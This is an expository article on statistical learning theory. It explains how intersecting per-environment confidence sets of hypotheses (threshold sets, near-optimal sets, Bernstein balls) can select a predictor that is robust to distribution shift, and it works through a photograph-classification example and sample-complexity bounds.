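# Intersecting confidence sets across environments to find a hypothesis that holds under distribution shift

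## The idea, the setting and the terms

Intersecting confidence sets across environments is a family of methods in statistical learning theory for choosing a predictor to use on data that differ from its training data, a situation called distribution shift. The learner has labelled examples from several sources, such as hospitals. For each source, it finds the set of predictors that the source's examples do not rule out, and it then outputs a predictor that belongs to every set. The hope is that such a predictor relies on patterns more durable than the peculiarities of a single source.

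An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary training. A learner must choose one of 1,000 candidate classifiers that name the animal in a photograph, and the photographs come from five sources, A to E. The "shape" rule uses the animal's outline and misclassifies 10% of the photographs from every source. The "background" rule uses the scenery. In A to D, the scenery matches the animal so closely that the background rule misclassifies only 2%, and no candidate does better. In E, the match is much looser, so the background rule misclassifies 30% and the shape rule is the best candidate.

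| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of shape | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Error of background | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Better of the two | background | background | background | background | shape | background |

The ordinary approach is pooling, in which the learner trains one classifier on the combined data from all the sources. If each source supplies the same number of photographs, pooling chooses the candidate with the lowest average across sources. That is background, with 7.6% against shape's 10%, provided that none of the other 998 candidates has a lower average. More photographs in the same proportions would make the two averages more certain but would not change the choice. The choice does depend on how large a share of the photographs each source happens to supply. If E supplies a share w, background averages 2 + 28w percent,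 which exceeds shape's 10% once w is above two sevenths, or about 29%.

Now let the learner demand an error of at most 22% in every source, a level between shape's 10% and background's 30%. Background passes in A to D, fails in E, and is out. Its excellent record in the other four sources cannot make up for the failure. Shape passes everywhere. This choice has a price: in a new source that resembles A, shape makes five times as many errors as background would have made, and it pays off only if the new source resembles E. (Worst-case training, which minimises the largest error over the sources, would also prefer shape to background here.)

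### Environments, hypotheses and risk

An environment is a source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. It is also called a domain, source or task. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) uses hospitals as its motivating example. A diagnostic tool that works well for patients at the hospital that built it can work noticeably worse at another, because hospitals differ in how they collect specimens and in the batches of chemicals they use, and their patients differ in diet, environmental exposure and genes. The target environment is the one where the chosen predictor will have to work, and the learner has few or no labelled examples from it. In *Rural Readiness*, the targets are rural populations that live far from any well-funded research hospital.

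A hypothesis h is a candidate predictor, a function from inputs to labels. The hypothesis class H is the fixed collection from which the learner chooses. The richness of H matters because a learner that can fit any pattern of labels has learned little when it fits the observed labels. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses in H can label in every possible way. Labelling d inputs in all 2^d ways takes at least 2^d hypotheses, so the 1,000 classifiers in the example have a VC dimension of at most 9, since 2^10 is 1,024.

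The risk of a hypothesis in an environment P is its expected loss there. In classification the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate, R_P(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y). The learner can't observe the risk directly, only the empirical risk, which is the share of errors on its sample of n examples. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, define the excess risk of h as R_P(h) minus the lowest risk that any hypothesis in H achieves in P. Subtracting the lowest risk distinguishes errors due to a poor hypothesis from errors due to a hard environment. Shape errs on 10% of the photographs in both A and E, but its excess risk is 8 percentage points in A, where background errs on only 2%, and zero in E, where no hypothesis in H has a lower risk. Background has an excess risk of zero in A and 20 percentage points in E.

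A confidence set of hypotheses is like the confidence interval in an opinion poll. The learner uses data from one environment to compute a subset of H, following a rule that ensures the subset contains a particular hypothesis h* with at least a stated probability. The probability is over random draws of the data, since h* is fixed and the set varies from sample to sample.

### The procedure and what it assumes

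With these terms the procedure takes three steps.

1. For each of the N environments, the learner computes a confidence set from that environment's examples.
2. It intersects the N sets. The hypotheses that belong to all of them are the survivors.
3. It outputs a survivor.

Each environment's confidence set can include the hypotheses whose measured error is no higher than a fixed limit, like the 22% above, or those within a margin of the lowest measured error in that environment. Any of these sets can exclude h* by chance. The probability that at least one does is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), so the learner has to divide its total failure probability δ, 0.05 in the example, among the environments.

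The method's central assumption is that H contains a shared hypothesis h*, one that is good in every source environment. The literature uses "good" in two senses, and the choice between them affects nearly everything that one can prove.

Dwork and colleagues assume that some hypothesis in the class has an error of at most α in every source environment, and they call such a hypothesis α-universal. It need not be the best hypothesis in any environment. They suggest 10% as a typical value of α. At that value, the shape hypothesis in the example is α-universal, although the background hypothesis has a lower error in four out of five sources. They then discard every hypothesis whose error exceeds a looser threshold β in at least one source. In the example, any β from 10% to just under 30% keeps the shape hypothesis and removes the background one. The assumption covers only the sources, so the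 α-universal hypothesis may fail badly in the target environment, and the theory has to allow for that.

In the other sense, good means optimal. Hanneke and Kpotufe assume that a single classifier h* has the lowest risk in the class in every source environment and in the target. Hanneke and Xu (2026) adopt the same assumption in *When More Data Doesn't Help*. Their main theorem states that a certain kind of learning is impossible, and such a strong assumption makes the result stronger, because what is impossible under favourable conditions is also impossible under worse ones. The running example violates the assumption, since the best rule is background in A and shape in E.

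Neither sense implies the other. The shape rule is good enough everywhere without being optimal everywhere. A hypothesis can also be optimal everywhere without being good enough everywhere, for example if the labels in one environment are so noisy that even the best rule in the class gets 40% of them wrong. Assuming that h* is good enough everywhere is more plausible for real data, because it allows for shortcuts like the background rule, which do better than h* in some sources for reasons peculiar to those sources. If h* is optimal everywhere, no shortcut can have a lower true risk than h* in any source.

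The case against pooling is much weaker when some hypothesis h* is optimal in every environment. Let w_i > 0 be the share of the combined data that comes from environment i. The pooled risk of a hypothesis h is the weighted sum of its risks, w_1R_1(h) + … + w_NR_N(h). Since h* minimises each term, it also minimises the sum. Any other hypothesis with the same pooled risk must tie with h* in every environment, because it cannot offset a larger risk in one environment with a smaller risk than h* in another. With unlimited data, pooling therefore also finds a hypothesis that is optimal in every environment, so in this setting intersecting can improve on pooling only when samples are finite.

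Some such gains are possible because sources can differ greatly in how informative a limited sample from them is. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the best way to combine finite data sets may leave some of them out, even when all the environments share the same h*. But they also prove that when label noise is low, plain pooling is close to the best any method can achieve.

Under the good-enough assumption, the gap between the two methods can persist however much data the learner collects. Since h* has an error of at most a in every environment, the winner of a pooled comparison has an average error of at most a. But with N equally weighted environments, its error in a single environment could be as high as N times a, or 50% for five environments and a ceiling of 10%. Background's 30% error in E is well within that bound.

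### Ancestry

The idea of keeping every hypothesis that the evidence allows, instead of one best fit, goes back to early machine learning. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described an algorithm that finds all the rules consistent with a set of positive and negative training instances. These rules form the version space, and each new instance eliminates the rules that conflict with it. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

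Strict consistency makes version spaces fragile. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* describes a program that learns which articles a user will read. If the user reads a single article that contradicts every rule in the class, the version space becomes empty, and one misclassified example can have the same effect. The textbook also describes the opposite failure, in which the class contains every Boolean function. The remaining rules then don't agree on any unseen example, so the program can't generalize. Intersection methods share this second problem, which is why their guarantees depend on the richness of H.

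Hirsh (1990), in *Incremental Version-Space Merging*, removed the requirement of strict consistency. The learner may start from arbitrary sets of concepts, as long as it can represent each set by its boundaries, and it learns by intersecting them. Hirsh used this to learn from some forms of inconsistent data and to combine what a learner infers from examples with what it derives from background theory. The multi-environment procedure has the same basic structure, since it also forms one set for each body of evidence and then intersects the sets. But Hirsh only restricts how the sets are represented, and gives no probability that they contain the right concept.

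Control engineers developed a similar operation to handle measurement error. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, considered a linear dynamic system whose inputs and observation errors are unknown except for bounds on their size or energy. The estimate is therefore a set of possible states rather than a single vector, and the approach became known as set-membership estimation. *Distributed interpolatory algorithms for set membership estimation* (2018) comes close to the multi-environment setting because it uses several observers. Each of N processing nodes stores the parameter values compatible with all of its own measurements, and the nodes cooperate until their estimates converge to a point in the global feasible set.

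Hard bounds on the noise play the role here that strict consistency played for Mitchell, and researchers have relaxed them too. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) starts from a set that contains the noise statistics with high probability, even if individual errors have no upper limit, and uses it to derive a confidence set, which contains the true parameters with high probability. In these estimation problems, the true parameter is part of the system that produced the measurements, so all the sets share a member as long as the model is right. Learning across environments offers no such guarantee, so in the photograph example the learner has to assume that at least one of the 1,000 classifiers is good in all five sources.

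### Other sets with similar names

Several neighbouring methods also compute sets from multi-environment data, and their vocabulary overlaps. A prediction set is a set of labels for one input, which might be "cow" and "camel" for a blurred photograph. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs prediction sets but calls them confidence sets. One of its methods repeatedly fits a predictor to all environments but one, measures the predictor's errors in the environment left out, and uses those errors to set the width of its prediction intervals. If the environments are exchangeable, meaning that the new one could just as well have been any of the old ones, then with high probability the intervals contain the labels of at least a chosen share of the examples in a new environment. This guarantee does not identify which hypothesis is good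 across environments.

In distributionally robust optimization, an uncertainty set is the set of probability distributions the learner might meet, and the learner minimises its worst expected loss over that set. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) intersects two uncertainty sets. One contains all distributions within a given distance of the training distribution, and the other contains those that could arise from changing particular variables, such as the age of the patients when a model moves from a large city hospital to a small rural one. The intersection leaves fewer shifts to guard against, so the learner is less pessimistic. Intersecting confidence sets of hypotheses instead reduces the number of candidate predictors.

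The most closely related concept is the Rashomon set, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* as all the hypotheses whose loss on a training set is within a margin θ of the lowest loss on that set. They use it to ask whether simple or interpretable models exist among the many that predict about equally well. A confidence set built from a margin over the best measured error has the same form, but θ in a Rashomon set can be any nonnegative number, so the set isn't guaranteed to contain h*. To turn it into a confidence set, the learner has to make θ large enough, given the number of examples and the richness of the class, that the set contains h* with the required probability.

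## Deciding which hypotheses one environment keeps

The procedure begins with one environment at a time. Suppose the learner has n = 2,000 labelled photographs from source A and has counted how many of them each of the 1,000 classifiers gets wrong. It must now decide which classifiers to keep, although every count contains some luck. Shape errs on 10% of all photographs from A, but on this sample it may err on 9% or 11%. A membership rule therefore has to allow for the distance between measured error and true error. (Invariant causal prediction admits hypotheses by a test of invariance instead, which takes data from several environments at once.)

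### The deviation radius

Hoeffding's inequality bounds this distance for a single classifier chosen before the photographs are sampled. If the n examples are independent and each loss lies between 0 and 1, the measured error R̂(h) differs from the risk R(h) by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). When n is 2,000, setting this bound to 0.05 gives t = 0.030. The inequality gives the same margin for a poll that asks 2,000 people one yes-or-no question.

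The learner is in a worse position than the pollster because it compares 1,000 measured errors and favours the lowest. Imagine 1,000 classifiers that all guess yes-or-no labels independently at random. Each has a true error of 50%, yet on 2,000 examples the luckiest one will typically show an error of about 46.4%. The learner needs a margin that covers all the classifiers together, and the union bound supplies it. The probability that at least one of |H| measured errors is off by r or more is at most 2|H|exp(−2nr²). Setting this to δ and solving gives the deviation radius:

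r = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

For 1,000 hypotheses, 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 10.6 and the radius r is 0.0515. So with probability at least 95%, all 1,000 measured errors are within 5.15 percentage points of the true ones. If the learner divides δ equally among five environments, each gets 0.01 and r grows to 0.0552.

The radius grows slowly with the number of hypotheses because it depends on |H| only through a logarithm. A class of a million classifiers would have a radius of 0.066. Halving the radius takes four times as many examples.

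The formula depends on two conditions that are easy to break. First, the examples must be independent. If a camera took the 2,000 photographs in bursts of ten nearly identical frames, the sample could be equivalent to as few as 200 independent photographs, and the radius would be 0.163. Second, H must not depend on the sample. If someone trained the 1,000 classifiers on these same photographs, |H| would have to be the number of classifiers that the training could have produced.

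Many useful classes are infinite, which makes ln|H| infinite too. One example is the class of rules that predict frost below some temperature t, with one rule for every t. The argument still works because hypotheses that label all the examples alike have the same measured error. On m distinct temperatures, the frost rules produce only m + 1 labellings. In general, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of m inputs when m is at least d, which grows far more slowly than 2^m.

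The true error still depends on the whole distribution, so the proof substitutes the error on an imaginary second sample of n examples. Only 2n inputs then matter, and a term of about d ln(2en/d) replaces ln|H|. Dwork and colleagues use a slightly tighter version, in which a learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/u² examples from the environment to estimate every hypothesis's error to within u. Solving for u gives an expression of the same form as r, with d in place of ln|H|. For the photograph example, the finite formula is simpler and has explicit constants.

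### Threshold sets

A threshold set suits a shared hypothesis h* that is good enough in every environment. Here h* has an error of at most a, and the learner wants to drop any hypothesis with an error above b. Dwork and colleagues, who call these two levels α and β, put the cut-off halfway between them, at q = (a + b)/2, and keep h if its measured error is at most q.

The rule works whenever r is at most half the gap, (b − a)/2. Suppose that all measured errors are within r of the true ones. Then:

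- if R(h) ≤ a, then R̂(h) ≤ a + r ≤ q, so h stays;
- if R(h) > b, then R̂(h) > b − r ≥ q, so h goes.

The rule may keep or reject a hypothesis with an error between a and b, because its measured error may fall on either side of q. In the photograph example, let a be 10% and let b be the 22% the learner will tolerate. The cut-off q is then 16%, and the radius may be at most 0.06, which the actual radius of 0.0515 satisfies. Meeting this limit requires n ≥ 2ln(2|H|/δ)/(b − a)², or at least 1,472 photographs.

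This sample size is pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, an error of 50%. The measured error of a hypothesis with true error p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 examples, that is 0.0112 at p = 50% but only 0.0067 at p = 10%. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a bound that goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, in which the key quantity is

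Λ = b(1 − a)/(b − a)²

and a sample on the order of Λ[d ln(eΛ) + ln(1/δ)] is enough. With a = 10% and b = 22%, Λ is 13.75, while the corresponding factor in the Hoeffding calculation, 1/(b − a)², is 69.4. The saving is largest when some hypothesis makes no errors at all. Then a = 0 and Λ is 1/b, so a tolerance of 5% gives a factor of 20 instead of 400. The bound has an unspecified constant in front, so these factors show how the requirement scales but not how many photographs to collect.

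No other procedure could do much better in the worst case. Dwork and colleagues consider M candidates whose errors are independent. One hidden candidate errs at rate a, and all the others err at rate b. A learner needs, on average, at least on the order of b/(b − a)² · ln M examples to identify the hidden candidate with probability at least 3/4. This holds even if the learner can look at the examples one by one and stop once it has enough evidence.

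Keeping h* is much easier than dropping every bad hypothesis. The learner keeps h* as long as the measured error of that one fixed hypothesis isn't too high, so the size of H doesn't matter. Suppose the learner allots 0.025, half of its failure probability, to the chance of dropping h*. With 2,000 examples, a cut-off of a + 0.030, or 13%, then keeps h* with probability 97.5%. The size of H matters only for the guarantee about the other hypotheses. Allotting the remaining 0.025 to that guarantee gives a one-sided radius of 0.0515, so every hypothesis in the set has an error of at most 18.2%. With the same data, the midpoint rule can't guarantee a bound below 20.3%. A learner that is confident about a can therefore get a tighter guarantee with a cut-off closer to a, although it is then more likely to drop h* if the error of h* is slightly above a.

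### Near-optimal sets

A learner may not know what error to expect. If even the best classifier gets 40% of the labels wrong, for instance, a cut-off of 16% rejects every hypothesis. A near-optimal set avoids this problem by comparing each hypothesis with the best one on the same sample. The rule keeps h if R̂(h) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + 2r, where ĥ is the hypothesis with the lowest measured error.

Here h* is the hypothesis with the lowest true risk in the environment. As long as all measured errors are within r of the true ones, h* is in the set, because

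R̂(h*) ≤ R(h*) + r ≤ R(ĥ) + r ≤ R̂(ĥ) + 2r.

The first and last steps use the radius, and the middle step holds because no hypothesis has a lower risk than h*. The margin has to be 2r because chance can make h* look worse by r and also make ĥ look better by r.

Every h in the set also has an excess risk of at most 4r, because

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + r ≤ R̂(ĥ) + 3r ≤ R̂(h*) + 3r ≤ R(h*) + 4r.

The second step is the membership rule, and the third holds because no hypothesis has a lower measured error than ĥ.

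Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, call the set of all hypotheses with excess risk at most ε the ε-minimal set. The learner cannot compute such a set, but the two proofs show that the near-optimal set contains the 0-minimal set, which consists of the optimal hypotheses, and lies inside the 4r-minimal set. *Help Me Help You* uses more abstract confidence sets, so that its results apply to any loss and any class for which one can build suitable sets. This matters for regression, where squared error can be arbitrarily large, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly.

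With 2,000 photographs, the margin 2r is 0.103 and the guarantee 4r is 0.206. Background's excess risk in E is 0.20, slightly too low for the guarantee to rule it out. Guaranteeing its removal would take 2,120 photographs. Even with 2,000, the rule will almost certainly drop background, because its measured error is likely to be about 0.20 above the lowest, nearly twice the margin.

In source A, the best hypothesis is background, but the learner is looking for shape. Shape's error is 8 points higher than background's, which is within the margin of 10.3 points, so the set will usually include shape. But the margin shrinks as the sample grows, and it falls below 8 points at about 3,300 photographs. Beyond that size, the set will tend to exclude shape. The rule is working correctly, because shape is not optimal in A and a larger sample makes this clearer. A threshold set, by contrast, still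 contains every hypothesis whose true error is below q, even with unlimited data.

### Bernstein balls

The margin 2r is the same for every hypothesis, which makes the near-optimal set larger than it needs to be. A classifier that gives the same label as ĥ on all but 40 of the 2,000 photographs can make at most 40 more errors than ĥ. A margin of 0.103 amounts to 205 photographs, so the rule keeps this classifier however many of the 40 it gets wrong. It also keeps every other hypothesis that differs from ĥ on 205 photographs or fewer.

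Yet this comparison should be easy. The two classifiers have identical errors on the other 1,960 photographs, and these cancel when the learner subtracts one measured error from the other. Only the 40 disagreements contribute to the difference, so it varies much less by chance. If two hypotheses disagree on a share p of inputs, the difference between their measured errors has a standard deviation of at most √(p/n). Bernstein's inequality uses this variance, whereas Hoeffding's uses only the range of the losses.

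Hanneke and Xu build this into the membership rule of an algorithm they call *Intersection of Bernstein Balls*. Let D̂(h, ĥ) be the share of the sample's inputs on which h and ĥ disagree. The rule keeps h if

R̂(h) − R̂(ĥ) ≤ C₀√( D̂(h, ĥ) · ε ) + C₀ε,

where the complexity term is

ε = (d/n) ln(n/d) + (1/n) ln(1/δ).

C₀ is an unspecified universal constant. The disagreement term, which contains the square root, makes the margin smaller for hypotheses that rarely differ from ĥ. The second term keeps the margin above zero even for hypotheses that almost never differ from ĥ.

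For a finite class, ln(2|H|/δ)/n can serve as the complexity term. With 1,000 hypotheses, 2,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.01 for each of five environments, the term is 0.0061. If C₀ is 1, the margin for a hypothesis that always disagrees with ĥ is √0.0061 + 0.0061, or about 0.084. For a hypothesis that disagrees on 2% of inputs, it is √(0.02 × 0.0061) + 0.0061, or about 0.017. The second margin is about 34 extra errors in 2,000 photographs, so the rule drops a classifier that differs from ĥ on 40 photographs and makes 35 more errors than ĥ on them. No one has proved the guarantee for C₀ = 1, so these margins are only illustrative, but the first is about five times the second for any C₀.

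The proof that h* stays is as short as before. It starts from an inequality that holds for all pairs of hypotheses at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) − R(h′) ≤ R̂(h) − R̂(h′) + C₀√( D̂(h, h′) · ε ) + C₀ε.

Setting h = ĥ and h′ = h* makes the left side nonnegative, because h* has the lowest risk. Moving the two measured errors to the other side then gives the membership rule for h*. This step requires no assumption about label noise.

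### The Bernstein class condition

How much the smaller margins help does depend on noise. They help most when a hypothesis that is nearly as accurate as h* must also agree with h* on nearly every input. The Bernstein class condition makes this precise. Hanneke and Xu say that an environment satisfies it with noise exponent β between 0 and 1, and a constant C_β of at least 2, if every h in H obeys

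D(h, h*) ≤ C_β · (excess risk of h)^β,

where D(h, h*) is the probability that h and h* disagree on a random input from the environment. With β = 0, the condition is always true, since a probability can't exceed 1. With β = 1, it is at its strongest, and disagreement can be at most a fixed multiple of excess risk.

Suppose h* always gives the true yes-or-no label, and an annotator flips 10% of the labels at random. Where h and h* disagree, h differs from the annotator's label with probability 0.9 and h* with probability 0.1. Each percentage point of disagreement adds 0.8 points of excess risk, so the condition holds with β = 1. If the annotator flips 49% of the labels, each point of disagreement adds only 0.02 points. A hypothesis can then disagree with h* on half of all inputs and still have an excess risk of only 1 percentage point. β is still 1, but C_β has to be 50, which makes the guarantee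 much weaker.

Exponents between 0 and 1 describe environments where the labels can be close to a coin flip, but only on a small share of inputs. Hanneke and Xu work out the exact requirement for a class of two hypotheses that differ on a single kind of input. If this kind makes up 2% of the inputs and C_β is 2, then for β = 1, h*'s label must be correct at least 75% of the time on those inputs. For β = 1/2, it only has to be correct 50.25% of the time, and this requirement weakens further as the inputs become rarer.

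Tsybakov's margin condition is an older way to describe the same kind of noise. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has a positive label. The condition requires that the share of inputs for which η(x) is within τ of 1/2 be at most Cτ^κ for every τ > 0. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that if H contains the best possible classifier, the margin condition implies the Bernstein condition with β = κ/(1 + κ). For example, if the share of these ambiguous inputs shrinks in proportion to τ, then κ is 1 and β is 1/2.

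The exponent β determines how quickly the hypotheses in the ball approach h*. If one of them has excess risk x, the Bernstein condition limits its disagreement with h* to the order of x^β. Since ĥ is also close to h*, the membership rule implies, roughly, that x ≤ √(x^β · ε) + ε. When the first term dominates, dividing both sides by x^(β/2) gives x^(1 − β/2) ≤ √ε, so x ≤ ε^(1/(2 − β)). The precise bound that Hanneke and Xu use is 32C₀²(C_β ε)^(1/(2 − β)). Since ε shrinks like 1/n up to a logarithmic factor, the excess risk falls at the rate n^(−1/(2 − β)), the best rate any learner can achieve from n examples under this condition.

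| Noise exponent β | Rate | Examples for an excess risk of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | 1,000 |
| 1 | n^(−1) | 100 |

A near-optimal set with a fixed margin of 2r guarantees only the first of these rates, however clean the labels are, because r shrinks like n^(−1/2). The Bernstein ball achieves whichever rate the environment's noise allows, and the learner doesn't need to know β because the membership rule doesn't use it. These rates don't determine how well an algorithm performs after intersecting many such balls, since the sources may differ in how informative they are about the target.

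### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule depends mainly on what the learner believes about h*. Threshold sets suit a hypothesis that is acceptable in every environment. Near-optimal sets and Bernstein balls both suit one that is optimal in every environment, but Bernstein balls make fuller use of the data. The photograph example shows what goes wrong when the rule and the belief don't match. The table lists what each rule would do if every measured error equalled the true error.

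| Rule | Shape in A | Background in A | Shape in E | Background in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set, q = 16% | keep | keep | keep | drop |
| Near-optimal set, n = 2,000 | keep | keep | keep | drop |
| Near-optimal set, n = 8,000 | drop | keep | keep | drop |
| Bernstein ball, n = 2,000, C₀ = 1 | drop | keep | keep | drop |

Only the threshold set would still keep shape in both sources if the samples were larger. The near-optimal set keeps it in A with 2,000 photographs because that sample is too small to show that background is better. The Bernstein ball discards shape at the same sample size. Shape and background can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is on at most 12% of the photographs from A. Shape's margin is therefore at most 3.3 points, well below its gap of 8 points. The Bernstein ball uses the sample more efficiently, so it discards shape, the hypothesis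 the learner wanted, with fewer photographs than the near-optimal set needs. With either of the last two rows, the sets from A and E have neither shape nor background in common.

A learner who expects h* to be only nearly optimal, with an excess risk of at most s in every environment, can widen the margin to 2r + s. Adding s to the earlier argument shows that this margin keeps h* and that every hypothesis in the set has an excess risk of at most 4r + s. Shape's excess risk is never more than 8 points, so s = 0.08 gives a margin of 18.3 points with 2,000 photographs. This margin keeps shape in A and still drops background in E, where background's gap is 20 points. The widened rule also works in an environment where every classifier has a high error, whereas a fixed threshold does not. But the learner has to know s, much as the threshold rule requires it to know a.

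If a is too low, the learner can discard h* itself. Suppose it assumes that a classifier with an error of 4% exists, and sets a = 4% and b = 16%. The cut-off is then 10%, which equals shape's true error, so each source keeps shape only about half the time. The probability that all five keep it is about 1 in 32. If the cut-off is below shape's true error, more data makes each source less likely to keep shape. At a cut-off of 9%, one source keeps shape about 7% of the time with 2,000 photographs and about 0.1% of the time with 8,000.

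The learner may not be able to detect the mistake from one environment. In E, every classifier has a true error of at least 10%, so a cut-off of 9% would probably leave the set empty, and the learner would notice. In A, background has an error of only 2%, so it stays in the set, and the learner cannot tell from A's data that the cut-off has removed the one hypothesis that works everywhere.

If a is too high, h* is safely kept, but so are more of the other hypotheses. For example, if a is 25% and the gap is still 12 points, b is 37% and the cut-off is 31%. Source E will then usually keep background, whose error there is 30%, so the data no longer separate the durable rule from the shortcut.

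The level b expresses how much error the learner will tolerate, whereas a expresses a belief about the world. Setting b too high has the same effect as setting a too high. With a at 10% and b at 52%, the cut-off is again 31%. Setting b too close to a requires more precision than the sample can give. By the Hoeffding calculation, a gap of 12 points requires 1,472 photographs from the environment, a gap of 6 points almost 5,900, and a gap of 2 points about 53,000. A learner that chooses a 2-point gap with only 2,000 photographs still gets a set, but it can't guarantee both that h* is in the set and that every hypothesis with an error above b is out.

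## What the surviving hypotheses promise in an unseen environment

A surviving hypothesis has passed a test in every source, but the learner will use it somewhere else. Suppose that shape and a "texture" rule both survive in the photograph example. The texture rule goes by the animal's coat and errs on 15% of the photographs from each of A to E. In a new source, F, most photographs are blurred, so texture's error rate rises to 60%, while shape's stays at 10%. The learner has no labelled photographs from F, so it can't tell which survivor to output. Any guarantee about its error on F depends on the assumptions made about F.

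### No assumption about the target

Without any assumption, no learner can promise a low error. Dwork and colleagues give a simple reason: all the sources might be identical to one another and very different from the target. In *Rural Readiness*, they therefore set a relative goal. Their benchmark set contains every hypothesis in H whose true error is at most b in every source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a predictor ĥ that satisfies

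R_T(ĥ) ≤ max R_T(h) + ε

for every possible target T, where the maximum runs over the benchmark set and ε is a small allowance.

With b at 22%, shape and texture both belong to the benchmark set. If the set has no other members, the bound for F is 60%, even if the learner outputs shape. If one of the sources had contained enough blurred photographs to eliminate texture, the bound would have been 10%. The learner can't compute either figure without labelled photographs from F. The only guarantee is that its output will do no worse in F than the worst hypothesis the sources did not eliminate.

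The source data alone justify no guarantee stronger than a comparison with the worst benchmark member. Even a learner that knew every source distribution exactly would learn only which hypotheses have an error of at most a on all of them, and h* could be any of these hypotheses. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and shape and texture disagree about one photograph. One possible target consists of that photograph with shape's label, and another consists of the same photograph with texture's label. Any classifier the learner outputs has 100% error on one of these targets. The source data are the same in both cases, so they can't justify a guarantee of less than 100% error that holds for both. The worst benchmark member also has 100% error on each target, so the guarantee relative to it is still achievable.

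Texture's higher error in the sources (15%, against 10% for shape) doesn't count against it in F either, because the learner has not assumed that errors in the sources predict errors in F.

### Why intersecting threshold sets is enough

Any member of the benchmark set satisfies the guarantee, even with ε = 0. The learner therefore only needs to find one such member, which intersecting threshold sets does, rather than the best hypothesis for the target.

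Dwork and colleagues analyse a learner that builds a threshold set for each source, using the midpoint cut-off q from the previous section, and outputs any hypothesis that belongs to every set. If the samples are large enough for the midpoint rule to work in all sources at once, h* survives and every surviving hypothesis belongs to the benchmark set. The guarantee holds even if the surviving hypotheses are only part of that set.

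The photograph example divides the failure probability of 0.05 equally among the five sources, so the Hoeffding calculation requires 1,696 photographs from each source, or 8,480 in all. A single source on its own would require 1,472.

### The cost of the guarantee

Dwork and colleagues show that the total number of labelled examples a learner needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

b/(b − a)² · N(d + ln(1/δ)).

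This number is sufficient for every class of VC dimension d. For the hardest classes it is also necessary, provided that b is below 1/4 and d is at least 10 ln N. The formula contains N as a multiplier, so with a, b and δ fixed, ten sources cost about ten times as much as one. Examples from one source do not reduce the number needed from another. (Finding a predictor that does well on N known distributions, with no unseen target, is much cheaper.)

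The proof that no learner can avoid the factor N builds on the search problem from the previous section, in which one hidden candidate errs at rate a and all the others err at a higher rate. The new construction contains one such search per source. For the photograph example, it would have 1,001 classifiers whose errors are independent. One, the special classifier, errs on 10% of the photographs everywhere. The other 1,000 form five groups of 200, and each group does badly in only one source.

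| Source | Special classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 28% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 28% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 28% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| E | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 28% |

The argument then has four steps.

1. Every classifier except the special one exceeds 22% somewhere, so the special classifier is the only member of the benchmark set.
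2. In the target, the true label is always the one that the special classifier predicts, and each of the other 1,000 disagrees with it on half of the inputs. A predictor with an error below 25% is therefore closer to the special classifier than to any other, so a learner that meets the guarantee has in effect identified the special classifier.
3. To do so, the learner has to tell the special classifier apart from the 200 members of group 5. In A to D they all err at the same rate of 10%, so only photographs from E can help. Even if someone revealed which classifiers belong to the other four groups, the learner would still face a search among 201 candidates. With M candidates in each group, such a search takes on the order of b/(b − a)² · ln M examples.
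4. The same holds for each of the other sources and its group, so the total is N times as large.

A class with N groups of about 2^d/N candidates each has a VC dimension of at most d. When d is large enough compared with ln N, the ln M in the third step is proportional to d. A second construction, in which the learner must decide which of two candidates is the special one, gives the ln(1/δ) term.

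This target is favorable because h* makes no errors there. The great difficulty comes from searching through the sources, and it remains even if the learner has to succeed only in this target.

The lower bound also holds for a learner that chooses where to draw each new example after looking at all the earlier ones. Such a learner gains little in the construction because it has to complete all N searches, and the results of one don't help with another. The learner that Dwork and colleagues propose fixes its sampling plan before it sees any labels, yet it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Adaptive sampling therefore can't greatly reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case, but it can help in easier cases. If the photographs from A eliminate all but three of the 1,000 classifiers, for example, the learner needs fewer photographs from B through E because it has to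 estimate the errors of only three classifiers there.

Allowing each hypothesis to fail in a small share of the sources removes most of the dependence on N but makes the benchmark set larger.

### Environments drawn at random

A stronger guarantee requires an assumption that connects the sources to the target. A common one is that all the environments are independent draws from the same distribution over environments. The sources are then a random sample of environments, much as the photographs from one source are a random sample from that source. The learner can then ask on what share of all environments a surviving hypothesis would fail, meaning that its true error would be above b.

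For a finite class, the calculation is short. Take a hypothesis that fails on more than a share γ of all environments. The probability that it nevertheless passes in N randomly drawn sources is less than

(1 − γ)^N ≤ e^(−γN).

By the union bound, the probability that any such hypothesis survives is at most |H|e^(−γN). Setting this to δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/γ.

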